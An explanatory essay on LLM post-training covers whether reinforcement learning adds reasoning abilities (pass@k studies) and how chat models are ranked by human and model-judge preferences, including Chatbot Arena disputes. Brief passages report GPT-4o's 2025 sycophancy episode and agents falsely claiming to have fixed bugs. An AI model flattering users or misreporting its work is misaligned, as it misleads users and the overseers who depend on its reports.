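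R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. (Some early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% for the single-answer score.) On the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels, accuracy went from about 55% to 90%. The responses grew much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model hardly used "wait" to interrupt itself until late in training, when the word suddenly became frequent.

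R1-Zero was in some ways the opposite of ChatGPT. RLHF had made GPT-3.5 more pleasant to use without improving its test scores much, while R1-Zero did far better on tests, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It scored only 46.6% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. DeepSeek then built R1 from the same base model using supervised fine-tuning and RL, some of it with reward models. R1's IFEval score rose to 83.3%, but its AIME score of 79.8% was barely above R1-Zero's.

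Even a jump from 15.6% to 77.9% may not reflect a new ability. The base model already solved some of these problems, and its single-attempt score doesn't measure how many others it could have solved with more attempts.

### What happens with more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, with k as high as 1,024. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on six benchmarks. They also tested programming and problems that combine mathematics with pictures.

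With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models clearly outperformed the base models. As the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it along the way. These are its scores on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

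| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model failed to solve.

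Yue and colleagues concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't give them fundamentally new ways to reason. To support this, they measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and found the probabilities well within its usual range. They checked only two AIME problems this way, so the pass@k results are much stronger evidence. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS in 2025.

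RL-trained models beat the base model in some comparisons. Three of the six RL algorithms tested gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the unseen competition problems, and all six did so on the easier MATH500. The programming and visual experiments also started from instruction-tuned models, so they show what RL added to an earlier stage of post-training, not to pretraining alone.

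Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every value of k. This training was supervised fine-tuning, which is a form of post-training, so the result shows that post-training can add abilities. It doesn't explain where the teacher got them. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, concludes that learning from a strong teacher works very well for smaller models but that surpassing the teacher takes large-scale RL.

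### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

Training can make a model score higher when it gets one attempt per problem but lower when it gets 256. For example, suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of attempts and B on 0.1%.

With 256 attempts, the chance of solving B at least once was originally $1-0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%. After training it is $1-0.999^{256}$, or 22.6%. Problem A is almost certain to fall either way. Averaging over the two problems gives:

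| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 11% | 62% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 45% | 51% | 61% |

The trained model is ahead for up to eight attempts, and the original is ahead from the ninth.

GRPO can produce this pattern because the model learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. With eight attempts per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' own training, all eight attempts at B fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Attempts at A give a mixed group 83% of the time. If A needs algebra and B needs a diagram, most of the training will make algebra more likely, and the model may start using it on B as well.

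The model may still solve B if a user tells it to draw a diagram. So a lower pass@256 shows only that sampling finds fewer solutions from the same prompt, not that the model has lost an ability.

### Lucky answers

Critics of pass@k point to lucky guesses, which are a particular risk on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a problem, so pass@k would count about 19 of the 30 problems as solved. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that tries many different wrong approaches could gain more from luck than a model trained with reinforcement learning that keeps repeating the same answers.

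Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them it reached the answer through valid reasoning at least once. On AIME, after they removed questions that were easy to guess, it did so for five of the six problems they could judge. The samples are small, but they suggest that luck explains only a minority of the base model's successes.

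It can be hard to decide whether a solution is valid. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct answers a problem about how many residents of a town own four different things. The model uses the right formula, but it adds up the possessions to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so it gets the correct answer of 73. The solution is clearly not a random guess, but a strict teacher wouldn't give it full marks.

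The programming results are more convincing on this point because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. In programming, too, the base models overtook the ones trained with reinforcement learning.

### Longer training and harder problems

Another objection is that Yue and colleagues studied small training runs. Their own run had 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight responses per problem, for a total of about 460,000 responses. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million responses, on a far larger model. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether more RL could give a model abilities its base lacked.

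In ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning (RL), Liu and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had stopped before new abilities could develop. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Liu's team trained models for longer and found that they reached kinds of solutions they had not produced before. The paper also cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which RL occasionally led to correct solutions that the base model could not reach.

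Yao and colleagues tried to explain both sets of results mathematically. They showed that the expected push on a token during training is proportional to the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.1% therefore gets roughly a hundredth of the push of an equally good one with a probability of 10%. Early in training, the more common token's probability grows faster, and the range of solutions narrows. Once that probability is close to 1, it can't grow much more. If the rarer token works better, its probability can then start to catch up, and the range widens again.

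This mechanism is plausible, but it was derived for a single choice, and a mathematical solution involves thousands. It also doesn't fit all the evidence. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, pass@256 was still falling at the end. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through the same mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the model's average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Longer training alone evidently isn't enough to widen the range of problems a model can solve.

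Chen and colleagues think the choice of problems matters more. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would probably solve it almost every time it was given 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With no successes to reward, this training could only make the failed approaches less likely, which presumably made other approaches more likely. Yao and colleagues found that learning only from the worse responses in each group preserved more of the base model's variety.

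Chen and colleagues found that, during ordinary training, some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. They argue that a falling average can therefore hide real gains. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts. The experiment with the failed problems is better evidence because it raised the average. But it shows only that RL can help a model find solutions within 256 attempts, and the base model might have found the same ones in 10,000.

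### Combining skills the model already has

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by inventing a task and controlling exactly what a model has learned before RL begins. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but never showed them the combination $f(g(x))$. RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. The result agrees with the algebra experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, where practice on single steps made multi-step problems solvable.

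In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) uses results like these to argue that whether RL creates abilities depends on the state of the base model. Qu proposes testing, before training, whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts and whether it can carry out each component skill separately. If it can do both, RL should make its successes more reliable. If it has the skills but never produces a complete solution, RL may teach it to combine them, but may also fail because there is nothing to reward. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first.

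To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. $F$ moves the first digit to the end, and $G$ adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Applying $F$ and then $G$ to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. The test problems required two to four operations in a row, including both $F$ and $G$. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training before RL | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
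|---|---|---|
| $F$ only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| $F$ and $G$ separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| $F$ and $G$, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| $F$ and $G$, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The second row is the most surprising. This model performed each operation perfectly but never solved a combined problem, and RL didn't help. A hundred combined examples were enough to produce occasional successes, and RL then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, RL typically lowered pass@k when k was large.

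Google's Gemma-3-1B, which had also learned the operations only separately, appeared to be an exception because it solved none of the test problems before RL and nearly half afterwards. But Qu found that before RL the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and RL had apparently built on those few successes. Someone who had checked only the test problems would have concluded that RL had created the ability from nothing.

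The measure of component skills worked less well. Some models that had learned $G$ only from combined examples scored almost zero on $G$ alone, yet RL still improved them on combined problems. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that measuring component skills improves predictions over measuring whole solutions alone. The experiments also used very small models on an artificial task whose steps were known, while there is no agreed list of the component skills in a research-level proof.

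### Skills that pretraining didn't teach

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) is more pessimistic about adding skills late. Part 4.2 of the series covers 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. In one test, the model reads the birth years of three people, each paired with someone else of the same age, and has to say when one of the second group was born. Most models did about as well as guessing among the three years, which would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the largest Transformers, the standard type of language model, reached about 50%.

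Allen-Zhu did no post-training in this study. The argument that such skills are hard to add later comes from earlier experiments, including one with a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions. The model hadn't learned to correct errors, and light fine-tuning didn't teach it to. Training all its weights worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining, and describes adding the skill later as "costly, though not impossible".

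The birth-year test may overstate the problem, because it appears to require the year immediately, without letting the model first write down which person shares it. Allen-Zhu's earlier work found that models do much better at some simple operations when they write out the facts first, a habit RL encourages. We therefore can't infer from a low score on direct answers whether RL could teach these models to answer correctly after a sentence of reasoning.

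R1-Zero learned to check its own work during RL, but this is compatible with the view that RL builds on abilities the base model already had. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this exposed it to many examples of reasoning and allowed it to generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. The pretraining data probably also included many examples of people correcting their mistakes, so RL didn't have to create this behavior from scratch.

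### The proofs of 2026

By 2026, AI systems were solving problems that no person had solved. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

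These results show that such systems can do more than repeat solutions from their training text. But a new proof isn't necessarily evidence of a new ability, since people can prove new theorems with techniques they have known for years. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, their search amounted to about a century of work. The model's size, pretraining, RL and the checking of proofs may all have been necessary. Crediting the whole system, as Li and Liu would, doesn't tell us how much RL contributed.

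OpenAI's other mathematics from that autumn depended less on a large team of agents. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This suggests that the model itself was very capable, but again doesn't show how much of its ability came from pretraining and how much from post-training. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same problems, with the same computing budget and the same checks.

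The base model might have almost no chance in such a comparison even if it knew every technique in the proof. Suppose a proof takes 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed less than once in $10^{22}$ attempts. At 99%, it would succeed about once in 150. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real systems can notice and repair mistakes, but the elicitation claim is still hard to apply to long tasks. RL could make every step more reliable without teaching the model any new ones, and the model could then produce a proof that nobody could ever have sampled from the base model.

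### How far "unlocking" still describes post-training

Guo and colleagues wrote that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that "unlocking" it, the word OpenAI had used in 2022, takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing for RL. Most of the evidence since then indicates that RL works best when the model already succeeds occasionally, so in that sense the 2022 lesson still holds.

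The idea that post-training only brings out abilities the base model already has is now a much less useful description of what people could do with the base model. In 2022, a carefully written prompt could give GPT-3 a good part of InstructGPT's advantage. Qwen2.5-7B could solve 69.1% of Yue and colleagues' competition problems when given 256 attempts at each, but only someone who already had the answers could reliably pick out the correct attempts. A student using the base model with one attempt would have got the right answer about a tenth of the time. RL nearly tripled that rate, which is a practical gain for the student whether or not the ability was already latent.

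RL also leaves some ability unused. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. It scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem and 362, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000.

Like other recent base models, DeepSeek-V3-Base was not a clean starting point. Guo and colleagues found that its web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek didn't deliberately train it on other models' answers. Some of what RL brought out in R1-Zero may therefore have come from the post-training of earlier chatbots.

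## Human preference win rates as the measure of chat models

Tests with right and wrong answers barely measured what people liked about ChatGPT. To measure the improvement, developers had to ask people which of two responses they preferred, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. In 2023 this became the usual way to rank chatbots.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot made by fine-tuning it, on an MMLU question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. Both correctly answered that the money supply increases, so a test would score them equally. But when then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B wrote "increasing the money supply" three times with small additions, while Vicuna explained effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

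Almost anyone would prefer Vicuna's answer, but Vicuna wrote in one example that mortgage rates may go up when the central bank buys bonds, though such purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4, acting as judge, called the answer relevant and accurate.

Zheng and colleagues also compared models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | MT-Bench |
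|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |

The smaller dataset, about 3,000 conversations, more than doubled the MT-Bench score but added only two points on MMLU. Using 77 times as much data added another ten points on MMLU and almost nothing on MT-Bench. A developer who used only one of these tests would have misjudged one of the two datasets.

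### From win rates to ratings

A win rate describes one pair of models, and 50 models make 1,225 pairs. To put them all on one scale, leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$p=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

The odds of a win, $p/(1-p)$, are then simply $s_i/s_j$. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, writes each strength as $10^{R/400}$, where $R$ is the rating. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

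$$R_i-R_j=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 400-point lead in rating means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. InstructGPT's reward model used the same logistic relationship, but it scored single responses, whereas a rating applies to a whole model.

The largest InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. The base-10 logarithm of the odds is 0.753, and multiplying it by 400 gives a lead of 301 points. Its 71% win rate over GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt gives odds of 2.45 and a lead of 156 points. Small errors in a win rate become fairly large on this scale. The margin of 3 percentage points around 85% corresponds to a range from 263 to 346 points.

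Subtracting the scores puts GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 145 points above GPT-3 without it, so labellers should prefer the prompted version about 70% of the time. The scale is useful because it can predict the result of a comparison nobody has run, but the prediction holds only if the gaps between models can be added and subtracted in this way.

Figures from Ouyang and colleagues suggest that win rates against a shared baseline don't always predict how often one model will beat another directly. Against OpenAI's supervised model, InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4% and the version of GPT-3 trained on FLAN's data had 29.8%. On the Elo scale, these rates put InstructGPT 176 points above the supervised model and the FLAN version 149 below it. With a gap of 325 points, InstructGPT should beat the FLAN version 87% of the time. When labellers compared the two directly, it won 78% of the time,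 which is a gap of only 220 points. The scale put the models in the right order but overstated the gap between them by more than the reported margins of error can explain.

Sometimes even the order of the models in a ranking has no meaning. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Suppose a third of users want code, a third want poems and a third want advice. From best to worst, users rank the models A, B, C for code, B, C, A for poems and C, A, B for advice. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

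*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists two more assumptions. A chain of comparisons must connect every pair of models, and the comparisons must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance.

### GPT-4 and Vicuna

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published exam results, benchmark scores and a win rate. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or the API, and labellers preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of them. The labellers judged whether a response was what the user would have wanted, without knowing which model had written it. OpenAI left out very short and very common prompts, such as "Hello, ChatGPT!", on which the two models would presumably have been hard to tell apart.

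GPT-4's 70.2% win rate over GPT-3.5 is equivalent to a lead of 149 Elo points, about half of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. Yet on a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. Comparing the two leads is rough because they come from different prompts and labellers, but GPT-4's smaller lead makes sense. GPT-3.5 could already handle many everyday requests well enough, whereas GPT-3 had often failed to attempt the task.

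Most university groups could not afford to pay people to compare thousands of responses. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-13B for about $300 on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, then used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 gave Vicuna a total of 638 points and ChatGPT 693 on 80 questions. Because Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, the team announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but added in a note that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific".

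The asterisk was necessary because, by the same arithmetic, the original LLaMA-13B had 74% of Vicuna's quality, which few people who had tried both would have accepted. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent. GPT-4 gave it 694 points against LLaMA and 638 against ChatGPT. Counting wins avoids treating points as amounts of quality, and by that measure GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

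### Model judges and Chatbot Arena

The Vicuna researchers followed this with MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. To test whether GPT-4's judgments could replace human ones, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 human judges, mostly graduate students. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

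These averages include many easy cases, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to an untuned LLaMA. Agreement was close to 100% for the most unequal pairs but only about 70% for the most evenly matched. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model is usually comparing an evenly matched pair. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) later compared GPT-4.1's judgments with people's votes. When both picked a winner, they chose the same one in 2,298 cases and opposite ones in 1,102, or 68% agreement.

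Model judges also had biases unrelated to quality. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, and its inconsistent verdicts usually favoured whichever answer came first. Asking twice, with the order reversed, and counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes most of this problem. In mathematics, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve. The failures fell to 3 when it solved each problem first and was shown its own solution while judging.

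The same group opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023, with people as the judges. A visitor types a prompt of their choice, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. New prompts arrived every day, so developers couldn't train on the answers as they could with a fixed test.

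The Arena originally calculated Elo ratings the way chess organisations do, adjusting both players' ratings after every game. This method suits chess players, whose strength changes over time. The researchers later switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once because it gives better estimates.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 battles for each of two pairs of models and look up the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. The students agreed with the original voters between 73% and 83% of the time. When they disagreed, the students mostly favoured the stronger model. Arena users preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of the battles, while the two students preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. An 81.2% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of 254 points, and 89.4% to a lead of 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most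 of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Ratings also depend on what people ask. In a small test with 30 prompts per topic and a model as judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 96.7% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53.3% of prompts about film recommendations. Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers, so a company choosing a model to process insurance claims could not assume the ranking applied to its work.

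Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were now using the Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

### Length and formatting

People and model judges both tend to prefer longer answers, and developers can exploit this. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

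GPT-4-based judging was still easy to influence. AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard from Stanford, has a model answer 805 fixed instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare its answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) reports that this rose to 64.3% when the baseline was told to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise but still include all the necessary information.

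Their repair was to estimate how much of each verdict was due to length. They fitted a regression of this form to the judge's past decisions:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(\theta_m+\phi_m\tanh(d)+\psi_m\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the quality of model $m$ relative to the baseline, $d$ is the difference in length measured in standard deviations, and $\psi_m\gamma_x$ accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. If $\phi_m$ were 1, making an answer one standard deviation longer would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 68%. Setting $d$ to zero estimates the win rate if both answers had been equally long.

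After this correction, the same baseline scored between 41.9% and 51.6%. One of the GPT-4 versions, which wrote fairly short answers, rose 20 places. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models in common, the increase could be due to chance. A developer could game the corrected score by cutting off the answers a model was doing badly on, because the regression would attribute those losses to the answers' length. Dubois and colleagues limited how large $\phi_m$ could become to prevent this.

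A preference for longer responses may not always be a bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates the amount of information in a response from qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and finds that length affects verdicts mainly through the amount of information. Someone who asks how to repair a bicycle may well need the longer answer. Raw and length-controlled win rates are better understood as measuring different things, and a leaderboard can publish both.

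The Arena made a similar adjustment, called style control, in August 2024. It added response length and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley–Terry regression. Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini fell in the adjusted ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

### Flattery

Praise is harder to correct for than length because a program can't easily count it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If people choose flattering answers, a reward model trained on their choices will reward flattery, and reinforcement learning will then produce more of it.

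On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and endorsing their worst impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In May the company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

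Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to these results, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. More preference data of the same kind would not have helped, since the users in the trial seemed to like the model.

InstructGPT's labellers were probably less vulnerable to flattery because they judged responses to strangers' prompts. A user may be delighted to hear that their poem is brilliant, but a labeller gains nothing from hearing this about a stranger's poem. Ratings from actual users tell a developer more about what those users wanted, but they also reward flattery more.

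### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which result to publish. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model at once and make only one public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the Arena's leaderboard for models that process images. Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and the academic laboratories had none.

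Every score contains some luck, so the best of many scores will usually be too high, which breaks the assumption of unbiased sampling. If 27 versions were identical and each score had a typical error of 10 points, the highest would on average be about 20 points above the true value. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

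Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, so the test did not show that the copies would end up in different positions. Arena is right, but a developer allowed to publish only the better score would still have benefited.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena pointed out that the result depended on how much variation the researchers chose to include. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in after release.

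New votes remove the luck, but developers who test many versions still have the advantage of finding the one Arena users like best. Arena defended this as a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument depends on whether the version Arena users like best is also best for everyone else.

Llama 4 gave people reason to doubt Arena's leaderboard. When Meta released the models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model second. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

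Singh and colleagues also argued that the largest companies received more of the Arena's data. They estimated that OpenAI's and Google's models had received 20.4% and 19.2% of it, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. To test whether such data helps, they fine-tuned a model with and without it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from the Arena, was 23.5% without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

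Several of the paper's researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It didn't promise to publish every private score, which was the researchers' main demand.

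### Preference ratings in late 2026

By then laboratories had begun to rely more on tests that a program can check. OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 focused mostly on competition mathematics, programming and science questions. OpenAI also reported a test in which people preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some ordinary language tasks. In March 2025 Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro by citing the model's first place on the Arena. Two months later, Anthropic introduced Claude 4 with its results on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix problems in real software and the software's own tests check the fixes.

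The Arena nevertheless became a large business. In September 2025 it began selling model developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue from this service had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in January. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena calls itself a neutral third party, but it now earns money from developers whose models it ranks. It also has a strong commercial reason to protect its reputation, since few customers would pay for a ranking they didn't trust.

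Arena has also expanded beyond human preferences to measure factual accuracy and how well models work as agents on tasks such as coding and document analysis, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). In October it added an Alignment Index. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that the index checks whether a model takes actions nobody requested, misattributes statements or facts, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

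Objective tests have replaced human preference mainly in work that has a checkable result. A program can run a model's code, but it can't determine which of two condolence letters is kinder. Researchers also still need people's judgements to check whether model judges are reliable, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) calls human preference an important reference for this.

Quick votes are less reliable for judging agents, though. If one agent reports that it fixed a bug and another says it couldn't, a user who doesn't run the code will probably prefer the first report, even if it is false.

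## Where the money and staff went after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT, some companies bought far more preference ratings than OpenAI had for InstructGPT. Spending on human data rose quickly after 2023, but post-training's share of compute stayed very small until late 2024, when o1 gave developers a different reason to invest in it. People often describe this as a shift of investment from pretraining to post-training. That would mean post-training's share of budgets grew, not just its total, and whether it did depends on whether one counts dollars or compute.

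### The laboratories in 2023

OpenAI had people working on RLHF long before ChatGPT. According to Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving started a team there in 2018 to fine-tune language models with human feedback. Ryan Lowe later led an effort to use the results in products, and that effort became a separate team. Barret Zoph, who joined OpenAI shortly before ChatGPT came out, wrote on leaving in September 2024 that he had helped John Schulman and others build its post-training team from scratch, so that team formed at about the same time as ChatGPT's release. Neither Christiano nor Zoph gives the number of staff or says whether those staff had previously worked on pretraining.

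Anthropic had also started early. It published about 166,000 preference comparisons in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

Google reacted more visibly, announcing its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and merging its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April. These moves are good evidence that ChatGPT made Google hurry, but the merged laboratory worked on every stage of training, so the merger doesn't show that Google favoured post-training.

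Meta provides the best evidence for the claim. In February 2023 it released LLaMA, a set of base models for researchers. Five months later it released Llama 2, which included chat versions. It added these because, according to the paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), public base models already matched GPT-3 but none was a suitable substitute for products such as ChatGPT, whose developers had fine-tuned them heavily to fit human preferences.

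### Llama 2's preference data

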